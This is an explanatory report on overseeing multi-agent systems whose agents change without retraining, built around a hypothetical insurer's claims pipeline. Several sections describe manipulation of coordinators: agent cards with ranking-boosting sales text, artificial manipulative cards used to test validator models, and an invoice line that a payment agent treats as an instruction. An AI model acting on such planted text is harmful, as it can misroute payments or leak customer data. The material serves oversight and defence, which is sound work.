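# Oversight of multi-agent systems whose agents can be added, removed or updated without retraining the coordinator

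## What an open, plug-and-play multi-agent system is

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that can affect one another's knowledge or actions. Often one agent, the coordinator, splits a job into parts, assigns them to other agents and combines the results. The system is open if its set of agents can change while it runs. It is plug-and-play if a new agent can join through a standard interface without anyone retraining the coordinator. Owners can extend such a system by adding an entry to a directory, but it is harder to supervise because the agents running today may differ from the ones someone tested and approved last month, and some may belong to another company.

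### Agents, coordinators and registries

An agent is a program that runs in a loop. It plans a step towards its goal, acts through the tools it has, observes the result and repeats. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for Australia's industry department, uses this loop to distinguish agents from simpler uses of language models. Its definition excludes a chatbot that answers one prompt and stops, and a fixed sequence of steps that includes a model call. A large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, does the planning. Software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions and returns the results to the model. The harness can also pause the loop at set points until a person approves the next step.

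The coordinator is itself an agent, and many sources call it an orchestrator. It hands parts of a task to other agents, called worker agents. It finds them in a registry, which is a directory of the agents available to it. The registry typically holds an agent card for each agent, a machine-readable file in which the provider describes the agent's identity, skills and address.

*MirrorMind* (2025) describes a research system with most of these pieces. It answers scientific questions using agents that specialise in one discipline or imitate how one scientist thinks. The coordinator works out which fields a question touches, divides it into subtasks and matches those against a registry that lists each agent's capabilities in ordinary language. It then sends the subtasks to agents, one after another or in parallel. Reviewing agents check the answers for factual errors and contradictions, another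 agent merges the answers into one text, and the coordinator returns it to the user. To add a discipline, the developers build and register a new agent without changing the coordinator's code.

Agents can be added, removed or updated without retraining the coordinator because its information about them is in text it reads, not in its model's trained parameters. Changing the text changes which agents the coordinator can choose from.

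### One claim from request to result

In a hypothetical example, an insurer's coordinator handles 400 claims a day with four worker agents: a document reader, a policy checker, a fraud scorer and a payment agent. The insurer runs all of them itself.

A customer files a claim for storm damage to a roof and attaches photographs and a builder's invoice. The coordinator sends the files to the document reader, which extracts the policy number, the date of the storm and the amount. The policy checker uses those details to look up whether the customer had cover for storm damage on that date. The fraud scorer returns a number for how suspicious the claim looks. The coordinator combines the results into a decision, which is all the customer sees. If the results support payment, the coordinator instructs the payment agent to transfer the money.

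Much depends on how the agents pass work to each other. Reid and colleagues recommend fixed fields over free prose. Their example is a claims pipeline with fields for the claim number, policy number, incident date, amount and supporting documents. Missing information is easy to detect in an empty field but harder to spot in a paragraph, where the receiving agent may fill the gap with a guess. In another of their examples, a chatbot passes on a contractor's travel request in prose without naming a departure airport, and the booking agent buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city.

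### Adding, removing and updating agents

The insurer's system changes three times in its first two months. On day 30 the insurer registers a repair-quote agent, which estimates what a repair ought to cost. An outside firm owns and runs this agent, under a contract with the insurer. On day 45 a new version of the fraud scorer replaces the old one under the same name. On day 60 the insurer removes the policy checker. If each change takes effect at the start of the day, the history looks like this:

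| Days | Worker agents in the system | Claims handled |
|---|---|---|
| 1–29 | document reader, policy checker, fraud scorer (old version), payment agent | 11,600 |
| 30–44 | the same four, plus the outside firm's repair-quote agent | 6,000 |
| 45–59 | the same five names, with the fraud scorer in its new version | 6,000 |
| 60 onwards | document reader, fraud scorer (new version), payment agent, repair-quote agent | 400 a day |

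Adding an agent gives the coordinator a new option, in this case a check on the builder's price. When an agent is removed, the coordinator loses an option, but the work still needs to be done. After day 60, someone or something still has to establish whether the customer had cover. The coordinator may give that job to an agent with a different purpose, attempt it alone or skip it.

An update is harder to notice. The registry lists the same five names on day 44 and day 46, yet the same claim may receive a different fraud score. Counting the agents is even less informative, because the system has four worker agents on both day 1 and day 60, but only the document reader and the payment agent are the same programs. An investigator needs a membership record, which lists the agents in the system at each date, with their versions and permissions. The table is a rough membership record that omits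 permissions.

*PLATO* (Saleh Abadi, Soh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of openness. "Agent openness" means that agents join or leave. "Frame openness" refers to changes inside an agent, such as new goals or capabilities, and the new fraud scorer is an example. "Task openness" means that the jobs themselves appear and disappear, as they would if the insurer began to accept claims for flooded cars.

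Openness also comes in degrees. *Modularity and Openness in Modeling Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) describes the ideal that agents can join and leave without any redesign of the rest, but notes that real systems seldom reach it. For example, a server that sends personalised information to its clients must still add each newcomer to the right distribution list. The insurer will face the same problem on day 30, when someone has to decide which photographs and invoices the repair-quote agent may see. In the most open systems, according to *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), agents may come and go at any moment without necessarily notifying the others.

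Open membership means that the set of agents can change during operation. It is separate from open source, which means that the developers have published the code, and from open access, which means that anybody may use the system. The insurer could keep all its code secret, let only its own staff use the system and approve each new agent by hand, and the system would still have open membership. A pipeline with four fixed agents would be closed even if its code were published and anyone could use it.

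### Earlier open agent systems

Plug-and-play multi-agent systems are older than language models. SRI International proposed the Open Agent Architecture in the late 1990s. A developer's guide, *Open Agent Architecture (OAA)*, uses the phrase "plug & play" for a design in which existing agents can benefit from one that joins later, and the paper *The open agent architecture* lists declarations of capabilities and requests for services among the main components. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a non-profit association, included a directory service in its specification for managing agents. JADE, a Java toolkit for building agents, also has such a service. A programming guide, *Discovery*, compares it to the yellow pages, where providers register and deregister their services and clients search for a provider. In FIPA-OS, another toolkit, agents could also subscribe to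 the directory and be notified whenever an agent registered, deregistered or modified its description, according to the toolkit's *Change Log*.

Those notices covered additions and removals, but they covered an update only if it changed the agent's description. A developer who replaced the program and left the description alone would have triggered no notice. Today's registries have the same problem. They also add a new one, because a coordinator with a language model interprets prose that a provider has written about its own product, whereas a JADE client looked up a type of service.

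Work on "open agent systems" continues in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error. Saleh Abadi and colleagues train simulated firefighters who drop out when they run out of suppressant, while fires start and burn out around them. Their method scores each task on the current list and summarizes the current team in a few statistics, such as averages and extremes, so both the list and the team can grow or shrink without retraining. They leave frame openness for future work.

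### Today's protocols: A2A and MCP

Many connections in these systems now use one of two standards. Agent2Agent (A2A) governs how one agent delegates work to another, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) governs how an agent uses tools and data. The insurer's coordinator might reach the repair-quote agent through A2A, while the fraud scorer queries a database of past claims through MCP.

Google published A2A in April 2025. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, dates the final text of version 1.0 to 12 March 2026 and the project's move to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP, to 17 August. MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026) still list 1.0.0 as the protocol version for a release of 2 November. The standard defines the agent card, the task, the message and the artifact, which is whatever the task produced. To delegate work, the coordinator obtains the agent card from a fixed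 address on the provider's website, from a registry or from its own settings. It then sends a message, and the receiving agent normally opens a task with an identifying number. The task's named states show whether it is submitted, working, paused for more input or authorisation, or has ended as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The coordinator can check the state at intervals, keep a connection open for updates, or supply an address to which the other agent sends them.

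The list of skills is the part of the card that matters most for choosing an agent. Ghumare compares its examples to "product copy" because a coordinator reads them when deciding whether to send the agent work. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* reference also requires a version number, so an update under an unchanged name can at least leave a trace. But the provider writes that number and could change the program behind the address without updating it.

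A2A treats the agent at the other end as opaque. The coordinator receives an agent card, a task ID and a series of task states, but no information about the other agent's model, memory, tools or plan. This lets companies cooperate without revealing trade secrets. But Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* that the same opacity makes it harder to find faults, verify work and assign liability. They expect serious use to require fuller audit trails than the protocol guarantees.

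The current edition of MCP, dated 28 July 2026, removes the opening handshake, so each request is now self-contained and includes its protocol version and the client's identity (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A client may ask a server what it can do before using it, but need not. Lists of tools come with an expiry time, and the client may reuse a stored copy until then, so an agent can be working from an old list for a while after the tools have changed. The edition also deprecates the protocol's own Logging feature, which will keep working for at least twelve months, but new software should not adopt it. Xiong and colleagues point out that a tool's description can explain how to call the tool but does not show that a particular call is authorised or safe. The same is true of agent cards.

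Evidence on how far companies have adopted such systems is mixed. The MCP project counts close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits, and the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports A2A in production across several industries. Both organisations have an interest in the protocols' success, and download figures do not show how many working systems exist. Reid and colleagues, who consulted insurers, banks, marketplaces and start-ups in mid-2026, found that deliberate coordination between agents was rare outside programming. They had not yet seen a company connect agents across several business functions through explicit protocols. Systems like the invented insurer's are technically straightforward to build, but in mid-2026 they were still some way ahead of ordinary practice.

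### One owner, several owners, no common authority

How much an organisation can do about an agent depends heavily on who owns it. Reid and colleagues sort systems into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under *singular governance* one organisation deploys every agent and can impose whatever rules it likes. Under *federated governance* several organisations put agents into a shared environment, and each controls only its own. They follow rules agreed among themselves or set by a go-between, such as a marketplace operator. In *open environments* agents meet through public infrastructure and no central authority governs them. Any common rules come from standards that participants adopt voluntarily. The grounds for trust weaken from the first arrangement to the third. A sole owner knows where its agents come from, members of a federation rely on the shared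 framework, and an agent in an open environment has to verify a stranger's claims or do without trust.

The insurer's system is under singular governance for its first 29 days. Adding the repair-quote agent on day 30 moves it to federated governance, even though the insurer still owns the coordinator and four of the five worker agents, because the outside firm governs the new agent and only the contract binds both sides. The insurer can inspect its own fraud scorer, change its instructions or switch it off. It can stop sending work to the repair-quote agent, but it has no right to inspect the program unless the contract grants one, and it cannot by itself recall photographs that the firm has already received. If the insurer had connected the agent with no shared rules, the system would have been in the open environments tier.

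Ownership of the underlying model does not determine the tier. If a vendor runs the language model behind the insurer's policy checker, Reid and colleagues count the insurer and the vendor as jointly deploying one agent, and governance remains singular as long as the insurer has authority over the system.

They also warn that a system can change tier without anyone registering a new agent. Suppose the insurer built its claims service for human customers, but a customer's personal AI assistant fills in the form and answers the follow-up questions. The interaction now includes an agent that the insurer does not govern and that is not in its registry.

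Openness of membership and tier of governance are therefore separate, since a company can add and remove its own agents every day under singular governance. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) does not separate them. It uses "closed" only for systems under a unified control plane and "open" only for those in which agents from many developers find each other and collaborate. The insurer's system becomes open on day 30 by that usage, but it had open membership from the start, since the insurer could have changed the set of agents on any day.

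### Oversight, accountability and evidence

Oversight is people's ability to see what agents do, understand it and intervene. All three are necessary. A claims manager has practically no oversight if she receives every message between the agents but cannot follow them, or if she understands a mistaken payment only after the money has gone.

Accountability means being able to decide whether an action complied with the rules and who must answer for it. Deciding who must answer requires a principal, the person or organisation on whose authority an agent acts. It also requires the delegation chain, the sequence from the principal's request, through each agent that passed work on, to the agent that acted. For a payment on day 20, the chain runs from the insurer through the coordinator to the payment agent. From day 30, a claim may also have a branch leading to the repair-quote agent, which answers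 to a different principal.

Auditability means that a system keeps enough trustworthy evidence for accountability. Much of this evidence comes from logs, which are records that software writes of events as they happen, such as tool calls, messages and approvals. A justification is an agent's natural-language statement of why it did or chose something. Suppose the insurer asks on day 50 why a roof claim went through. The log might show that the fraud scorer returned a low score, the repair-quote agent sent an estimate, and the payment agent transferred the money four seconds later. The coordinator's justification might be that the estimate matched the builder's invoice. That justification is faithful if the match produced the decision, but unfaithful if the coordinator would have paid on the low fraud score whatever the estimate was.

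## How a coordinator chooses an agent it was not trained with

The insurer registers the repair-quote agent on day 30, and the coordinator can use it on the next claim, although nobody trained the coordinator's model with that agent. The coordinator chooses agents by reading their descriptions, so whoever writes the descriptions has some influence over how the insurer handles a claim.

### From discovery to the result

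*We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) traces a task through the A2A protocol, from discovering agents to calling one. Once the coordinator has discovered the agents, it fetches their agent cards. Version 1.0 of the protocol defines 14 fields for a card, eight of them compulsory. Most fields hold addresses, version numbers and technical settings, which ordinary software can process. The name, description, skills list and provider details contain free text. The harness copies this text into the model's context, which is the full input the model uses to produce its next output.

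The model selects an agent using that context, which now holds the claim, the insurer's standing instructions and the descriptions of the agents. It outputs the name of an agent and a subtask for it, and the coordinator delegates the subtask by sending the agent a message. The result goes into the same context, and the model decides whether to call another agent, try again or finish. Text from the outside firm therefore reaches the insurer's model twice, first as a description and later as a result, and the protocol does not require a person to look at it either time.

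When a coordinator has dozens or hundreds of agents, reading every agent's description for each request becomes slow and expensive. Microsoft's *Patterns for Building a Scalable Multi-Agent System* (2025), an engineering post about a retailer's voice assistant, describes a way to filter the agents first. Developers write at least five sample requests for each agent, such as "Track my recent order". Software converts the samples into vectors, which are lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings. It then compares each customer's request with the samples and sends only the agents with the closest matches to a supervisor agent, which decides their order and merges their answers.

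If a request needs only one agent and the match is very strong, the system skips the supervisor and calls that agent directly, so the choice depends only on the sample requests. Microsoft requires new agents to have descriptions and sample requests that do not overlap with those of existing agents, to keep agents from being confused with one another. An agent's chance of being chosen depends on other agents' descriptions as well as its own.

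### The choice as a function with fixed weights

Let $x$ be the task, $D = (d_1, \dots, d_n)$ the list of descriptions in the context, and $\theta$ the weights of the coordinator's model, which are the numbers that training sets. The chosen agent is

$$a = f_\theta(x, D).$$

Training ends before the system starts work, so $\theta$ stays fixed. $D$ comes from the registry and can change at any time. If the chosen agent $a$ turns the task into a result $g_a(x)$, the output of this one step is

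$$y = g_{a}(x), \quad \text{where } a = f_\theta(x, D).$$

The insurer's three changes affect different parts of this expression. On day 30, $D$ gains a description. On day 45, the fraud scorer's $g$ changes, while $D$ may stay the same. On day 60, $D$ loses the policy checker's description. The coordinator's $\theta$ is the same on all three days. If the insurer's rule is to review the coordinator whenever someone retrains it, none of these changes triggers that review, even though the same claim may take a different route through the system on day 29, day 50 and day 61.

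An edit can also affect agents whose entries did not change. The model receives all the descriptions together, so a new description can change its choice between two existing agents. For example, if the repair-quote agent's card mentions builders' invoices, the coordinator might start sending it invoices that used to go to the document reader. Because $D$ is a list, reordering the registry also changes the input.

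The coordinator can choose different agents for the same task even when its weights and $D$ stay the same, because language models usually pick their words with some randomness. $f_\theta$ is therefore better understood as giving each agent a probability. Developers can turn off most of the randomness, as Microsoft recommends. The choice still depends on $D$, which has one advantage for the insurer, since deleting a bad entry stops new work from reaching that agent without any retraining.

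### General models and the Conductor

The simplest way to build such a coordinator is to give a general language model the agents' descriptions. The model can infer roughly what a fraud scorer does because its training data included text about fraud, but it has had no feedback on how well these particular agents perform.

Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, asked GPT-5 to coordinate seven worker models on four benchmarks of coding, mathematics and science. It averaged 60.0% with all seven workers available and 70.0% with only the three strongest. GPT-5 had given the weaker models jobs that did not suit them, such as the final check of an answer, and the answers then often failed the formatting rules. Nielsen and colleagues attribute such mistakes to prior beliefs about the workers that did not match their performance.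 Adding an agent to the registry can therefore make results worse, even though the coordinator is free to ignore it.

The paper's own coordinator, the Conductor, is a small model with 7 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning on 960 problems. For each problem it writes a plan of up to five steps as three lists: which worker does each step, what instruction the worker gets, and which earlier results the worker may see. The reward is 1 if the final answer is right, 0.5 if it is wrong, and 0 if software cannot read the lists. The Conductor averaged 75.6% on the same four benchmarks.

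To prepare the coordinator for a changing pool of workers, Nielsen and colleagues trained it further on problems that each came with a random subset of the seven. When they then tested it with only the open-weight workers (models whose weights anyone can download), it beat Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model than any of them, by almost 10% under the same limits on output length. With only the proprietary workers, it did as well as before the extra training.

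The paper describes this as adapting to arbitrary sets of agents, but every set in the tests came from the same seven workers. The Conductor also sees the workers only under labels such as "Model 0" and "Model 1", to keep familiar names from biasing it. These labels contain no advertising, but they also give no hint of what an unfamiliar worker can do. The results are good evidence that a trained coordinator can cope when known agents drop out. They do not cover the insurer's situation on day 30, when an agent arrives that was never in the pool.

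### PLATO: a score for each item on the list

PLATO, the method that Saleh Abadi and colleagues tested on simulated firefighters, works in the opposite direction. Each agent picks a task, and no coordinator hands tasks out. It is still useful here because its choice over a changing list has a form simple enough to write down. For each fire $x$ on the current list, the network combines a vector $k_x$ that describes the fire with a vector $q$ that summarises the team:

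$$u_x = v^\top \tanh(W_K k_x + W_q q), \qquad P(x) = \frac{e^{u_x}}{\sum_{x'} e^{u_{x'}}}.$$

The matrices $W_K$ and $W_q$ and the vector $v$ are fixed after training, so a new fire only adds one score and one term to the sum. "Do nothing" is always an option. If the team is unchanged, a new fire reduces the probabilities of the other options proportionally, so their ranking stays the same. With a language model that reads all its descriptions in one context, the ranking may change.

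Saleh Abadi and colleagues prove that their method, PLATO, is well defined for any number of agents and tasks, and that the order in which they appear makes no difference. The only evidence that its choices are good comes from simulations, where results were strong on grid sizes it was trained on and mixed on others. On a 4×4 grid, with fires starting and spreading and firefighters dropping out, PLATO scored 149 points. The next best method, a simple rule of fighting the largest fire, scored 81. When the researchers trained PLATO on a 2×3 grid and moved it to a 4×4 grid without retraining, it scored 14 in the same conditions, while another method scored 49. After training on a 3×3 grid, it outscored the other methods on a 5×5 grid in all three settings with openness.

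PLATO also needs the same measurements for every task, such as a fire's position and size. An insurer could record comparable measurements for its own agents, but an agent card from an outside firm is mostly prose.

### SAT: replacing an agent without a coordinator

*SAT* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses "plug-and-play" in a narrower sense. Its method, Sequential Agent Tuning (SAT), trains a team of language models that has no coordinator. It updates one model at a time and limits how much each update can change that model's output probabilities. The change is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ.

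A replacement has to go through an alignment step before it joins. The step blends the newcomer's probabilities $\pi_{\text{pre}}$ for each output $a$ in situation $s$ with those of the agent it replaces, $\pi_{\text{cur}}$:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{pre}}(a \mid s)^{\frac{1}{1+\lambda}} \; \pi_{\text{cur}}(a \mid s)^{\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}}.$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the newcomer behaves as its makers trained it, and as $\lambda$ grows it behaves more like its predecessor. SAT uses the smallest $\lambda$ that keeps the newcomer within the limit. If the newcomer stays within the limit, a theorem gives a lower bound on how much the team's expected reward changes over a round of training. The bound is an expected gain minus penalties for the shift in behaviour, estimation error and the limited number of samples.

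The guarantee applies only when one agent replaces another, not when an agent is added or is removed without a replacement. It covers reward on the training task, not safety. It also requires access to both models' output probabilities. The insurer might have these for its own fraud scorer, but it would not get them for the repair-quote agent through A2A.

In the experiments, a team of three 4-billion-parameter models scored 56.5 on a combination of mathematics and reasoning tests. Replacing two of them with 8-billion-parameter models from the same family raised the score to 66.9. Replacing one of the original three with Llama 3.1-8B, a model twice the size from another family, lowered the score slightly, to 55.9. This drop is consistent with the theorem, whose bound falls below zero when the penalties exceed the gain.

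### When independently built agents have to agree

Choosing a suitable agent helps little if the coordinator and the agent interpret each other's signals differently. Zero-shot coordination is the ability to work with an unfamiliar partner on the first attempt, without joint training or earlier communication. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability with nine small cooperative games.

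In one game, the first player sees either a cat or a dog, and the second player has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. The first player can turn a lamp on or off without losing points, but the two have never agreed what the lamp means. The first player can instead remove the wall between them, which takes 5 points from the pair's score but lets the second player see the animal. This guarantees the pair a net 5 points, the best they can do without an agreed code.

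Many models used the lamp anyway. In one failed round, Gemini 3 Pro took "on" to mean the cat and GPT-5.2 took it to mean the dog, each on the grounds that its reading was the natural one. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast failed often in seven of the nine games, even though each was playing with a copy of itself. Translating the lamp game into German changed how some models played, although the payoffs were the same.

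More capable models were not reliably better. Qwen3-14B found the best strategy, but the far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall much less often than the older GPT-5.2. More reasoning effort, however, led Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to remove it more often. An insurer therefore could not count on upgrading its model to fix this kind of problem.

Hayler and colleagues gave the models a shared principle by adding a short text to their prompts that told them to avoid any strategy that relies on an arbitrary convention. Failures became less frequent in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. However, the text made the models too cautious in games where the players had to develop a convention as they went along. It also did little for agents that wrote their strategy as program code, except in two games.

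Coordination is easier in real systems than in these games, because a coordinator can ask the other agent what it meant, and A2A gives both sides a common format for tasks. But the agents can still interpret the same message differently. Suppose the repair-quote agent returns an estimate of zero when the photographs are too blurred to judge, and the coordinator takes zero to mean that there is no damage. The customer then gets nothing, even though both agents followed the protocol. The insurer and the firm could prevent this by writing down what zero means, but only if someone anticipates the ambiguity.

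### How wording and list order affect the choice

The coordinator's main evidence about a new agent is a description written by the agent's provider, who benefits if the coordinator picks it. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) measured how much sales language and position in the list affect such choices. In the experiments, a model chose between tools rather than agents, but the task is similar because the model also had to choose from short descriptions written by competing providers.

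Wang built pairs of tool listings that differed in one respect and gave a model requests that required it to call exactly one of the two tools. The requests covered 14 areas, including weather forecasts, email and web search. The praise contained no verifiable claims, as in "A world-class weather forecast tool". The strongest version combined superlatives, claims of popularity, endorsements and promises of good outcomes. Each pair appeared in both orders, so a preference for the first position could not be mistaken for a preference for praise.

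Two of Wang's studies were preregistered, which means that the hypotheses and the analysis were fixed before the data came in. They covered two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. These are the main preregistered results, from the 11 areas used for the primary analysis (only three of them for the smaller set of praise trials with GPT-5.4-mini):

| Comparison | Measure | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini |
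|---|---|---|---|
| All four kinds of praise against none | Share choosing the praised tool | from 53% to 96% | from 47% to 90% |
| A checkable specification against none | Change in share choosing that tool | +28 points | +40 points |
| Two identical listings | Lead of the first-listed tool | 72 points | 72 points |
| Structured fields against prose with praise | Change in share choosing the capable tool | +14 points | +4 points |

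Empty praise worked at least as well as a verifiable fact. When two listings were identical, the first one got about 86% of the choices, a lead of 72 percentage points. If the insurer listed two equally good repair-quote agents, a coordinator with this bias would send most of the work to whichever came first, and the insurer might mistake that for a judgement of quality.

Wang held back three areas until the analysis was final. In those areas, the combined praise still added 35 points for GPT-5.4-nano and 31 for GPT-5.4-mini, but no single kind of praise had a statistically significant effect. The preregistered hypotheses about praise required more than the combined effect, so they failed there. All the preregistered results are provisional until independent raters check that the praise phrases contain no factual claims.

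Structured fields list a tool's abilities and limits as separate entries, such as a maximum number of email recipients. They helped only when the choice depended on a numeric limit, where they raised the share of correct choices from 49% to 88% for GPT-5.4-nano and from 89% to 100% for GPT-5.4-mini. When one tool lacked the region or language that the task needed, both models chose correctly every time in every format.

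Wang also ran analyses of the same trials that were not preregistered. Without praise, GPT-5.4-nano chose correctly in 84% of the prose trials, so the fields had helped mainly by weakening the effect of praise. Praise raised the share of trials in which it picked a tool whose numeric limit was too low for the task from 16% to 51%, and for GPT-5.4-mini from zero to 21%. These errors were most common when the request and the limit were harder to compare, for example because they used different units. An insurer should therefore worry more about a repair-quote agent with a limit on the size of the loss it can price than about one that covers the wrong country.

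An earlier exploratory study covered more models, but its sales texts were also longer and hinted at extra abilities, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size. All five models in its main comparison preferred the sales-heavy description, choosing it in 68% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 95% (DeepSeek-V3) of trials. When both listings were neutral, the OpenAI models and DeepSeek-V3 favoured the first, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first only 21% of the time. Labelling the promoted tool "Sponsored" reduced its share by 26 to 34 percentage points in four of the five models. A general warning in the instructions that some tools came from commercial partners had a detectable effect on only one model.

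Because remedies on the coordinator's side worked for only some models, Wang recommends that the registry publish agents' limits in fields it controls, keep sales text away from the model and shuffle the list. Nobody has yet tested these measures together in a full registry, and the reliability of each field depends on how well its contents are checked. Shuffling spreads position bias evenly across providers but doesn't remove it from any single choice, so two identical claims could go to different agents just because the list order changed.

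Providers have little reason to leave out praise voluntarily. In Wang's simple economic model, each provider gains by adding praise whatever its competitors do, as long as the praise costs little to write. Once all of them have added it, their shares of the work return to what they were before. The model does not show whether a coordinator would mention praise or list position when asked for its reasons.

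### Public agent cards and their signatures

To see what real descriptions look like, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues checked 36.1 million internet domains for agent cards and found 310 valid ones, about one per 116,000 domains. This search misses cards in private registries like the insurer's, so it is a poor measure of how many companies use A2A internally.

Two annotators read all the cards independently and agreed on 300 of them. After discussing the other ten, they classified 282 cards as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious, so about 9% raised some concern. The malicious card contained promotional text meant to make coordinators recommend its agent first. The annotators judged only the text and did not test the agents, so a benign label does not mean that an agent is safe or competent.

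A company could have another model screen each card before the coordinator reads it. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues tried nine models as validators and gave them no tools or memory, so that a card that misled a validator could do no further damage. One of their tests used 260 artificial cards covering ten kinds of manipulation, from attempts to influence the ranking to false claims about abilities. With the same instructions and cards, the share of bad cards that a validator caught ranged from 25.8% for Mistral Nemo to 92.3% for GPT-5.5.

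A validator with high recall can also flag many benign cards. Among the 310 real cards, GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 that the annotators had marked as suspicious or malicious and wrongly flagged 14 benign ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but also flagged 129 benign cards. A person checking every flagged card would have to read 39 with GPT-5.5 and 157 with Claude Haiku 4.5. The choice of model is therefore the most important detail missing from a company's report that says only that "an AI model screens all agent cards".

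A2A also lets providers sign their cards but does not require it. The provider uses a secret key to compute a signature from the card's text. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the secret key signed the card and that its text has not changed since.

A valid signature thus proves where the card came from and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the card is true, because a provider can sign an exaggerated description as easily as an accurate one. Suppose the outside firm promises on its card that its agent can estimate any kind of roof. The signature proves that the firm made the promise, which could help the insurer in a dispute. To check whether the agent can price a slate roof, the insurer could test it on old claims before admitting it. The firm could still replace the program after that test, and the signature would remain valid because it covers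 only the card.

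## What an earlier approval still covers after agents are added, removed or updated

Suppose the insurer approved its claims system just before day 1. Its staff ran old claims through the four worker agents, compared the results with the decisions people had made at the time, and signed a form. By day 60 two of those four programs have gone and two others have arrived, but the form is still on file. An argument in four steps leads to the conclusion that it no longer covers the system:

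1. The insurer based its approval on tests of one particular set of agents.
2. How the system handles a claim depends on which agents are in it.
3. Adding, removing or updating an agent opens routes through the system that nobody tested, or puts a different program on a route that somebody did test.
4. So the tests are not evidence about the changed system, and an approval that rests only on them does not carry over.

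The changed system may work as well as the old one, or better, but the insurer can no longer use its tests to show this. An approval can also rest on something other than tests. If the payment service refuses any transfer above a set amount, that limit never depended on four particular agents behaving well, so it may still apply after they are replaced.

Reid and colleagues reach a similar view from the testing side. They recommend testing the assembled system in the configuration that will go into service, because agents that each pass their own safety evaluation can still fail together. Some behaviour emerges only when agents interact, often over several rounds. Such testing is hard to do well because the agents and the links between them can change during deployment, and the number of possible states grows combinatorially with the number of agents. Testers also have to repeat each run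 many times, because two runs from the same starting point can end differently.

### Counting the possible chains

For this count, a chain is an ordered list of worker agents that handle a claim one after another, with no agent appearing twice. A system with $n$ worker agents has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of agents, and its number of possible chains is

$$C(n) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{n!}{(n-k)!},$$

where $k$ is the length of the chain. Four agents give 4 + 12 + 24 + 24 = 64 chains. Five give 5 + 20 + 60 + 120 + 120 = 325. When the repair-quote agent joins on day 30, the pairs therefore go from 6 to 10 and the chains from 64 to 325, and all 261 new chains run through the new agent.

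| Days | Worker agents | Pairs | Possible chains | Chains made up only of programs from day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–29 | 4 | 6 | 64 | 64 |
| 30–44 | 5 | 10 | 325 | 64 |
| 45–59 | 5 | 10 | 325 | 15 |
| 60 onwards | 4 | 6 | 64 | 4 |

From day 60 there are 64 chains again, but only four consist entirely of programs the insurer tested before day 1: the document reader alone, the payment agent alone, and the two together in either order.

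Most of the 325 chains will never occur, since a sensible coordinator does not start with the payment. Simple rules reduce the number further. For example, 129 chains remain if the software lets the payment agent act only as the last step. The count gives a rough idea of how much the old tests cannot have covered, but it does not measure risk, because one bad chain can do a lot of damage while hundreds of others are harmless.

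### Adding an agent

The document reader can open everything a customer sends in, including bank details and sometimes medical letters, but it cannot send anything outside the company. The repair-quote agent can send data outside, because it runs on the outside firm's computers, but it has no access to the insurer's files. A tester who examines either agent alone will find nothing wrong. Once both are in the system, the coordinator can pass the document reader's full output to the repair-quote agent, and a customer's bank details then leave the company along with the photographs of the roof. This can happen without anyone intending it if the coordinator treats more context as more helpful.

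A new agent can also influence actions that it has no permission to take. Suppose the repair-quote agent's estimate includes a line copied from the builder's invoice, stating that the full amount is due today. The coordinator passes the estimate to the payment agent, which treats that line as an instruction to pay. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy because it uses its own permission on behalf of a requester that lacks that permission. Reid and colleagues consider agents built on language models especially prone to this, since developers generally do not train models to question the authority behind an instruction. In a variant of the problem, an agent that lacks a permission launches a second agent that has it.

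Before day 30, every agent that could write into a claim's file belonged to the insurer, so a test run on the payment agent before then could not have covered requests that started with an outside firm.

Results can get worse even without a leak or an unauthorised payment, as they did when GPT-5 could also choose weaker workers. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four types of team in 260 configurations, giving teams and single agents the same computing budget. Teams led by a coordinator did 80.8% better than single agents on financial analysis but 50.3% worse on planning tasks in Minecraft. Agents could research different parts of the financial questions at the same time. The Minecraft tasks were sequences of a few short steps, so dividing them up mostly added messages between agents.

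Kim and colleagues also varied team size from one agent to nine. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, results peaked at seven agents. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, a team under a coordinator gained little from growing beyond five agents. These models are from 2025 or earlier, so the exact turning points are probably out of date. The study also fixed the computing budget, a limit that doesn't apply to an insurer that can buy more computing.

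### Removing the agent that did the checking

On day 60 the insurer removes the policy checker. In the original tests, the policy checker stopped a claim from a customer without storm cover. Without that check, the coordinator may treat a valid policy number in the document reader's output as evidence of cover and pay the claim. A reviewer might still approve the removal without much scrutiny because it adds no new program.

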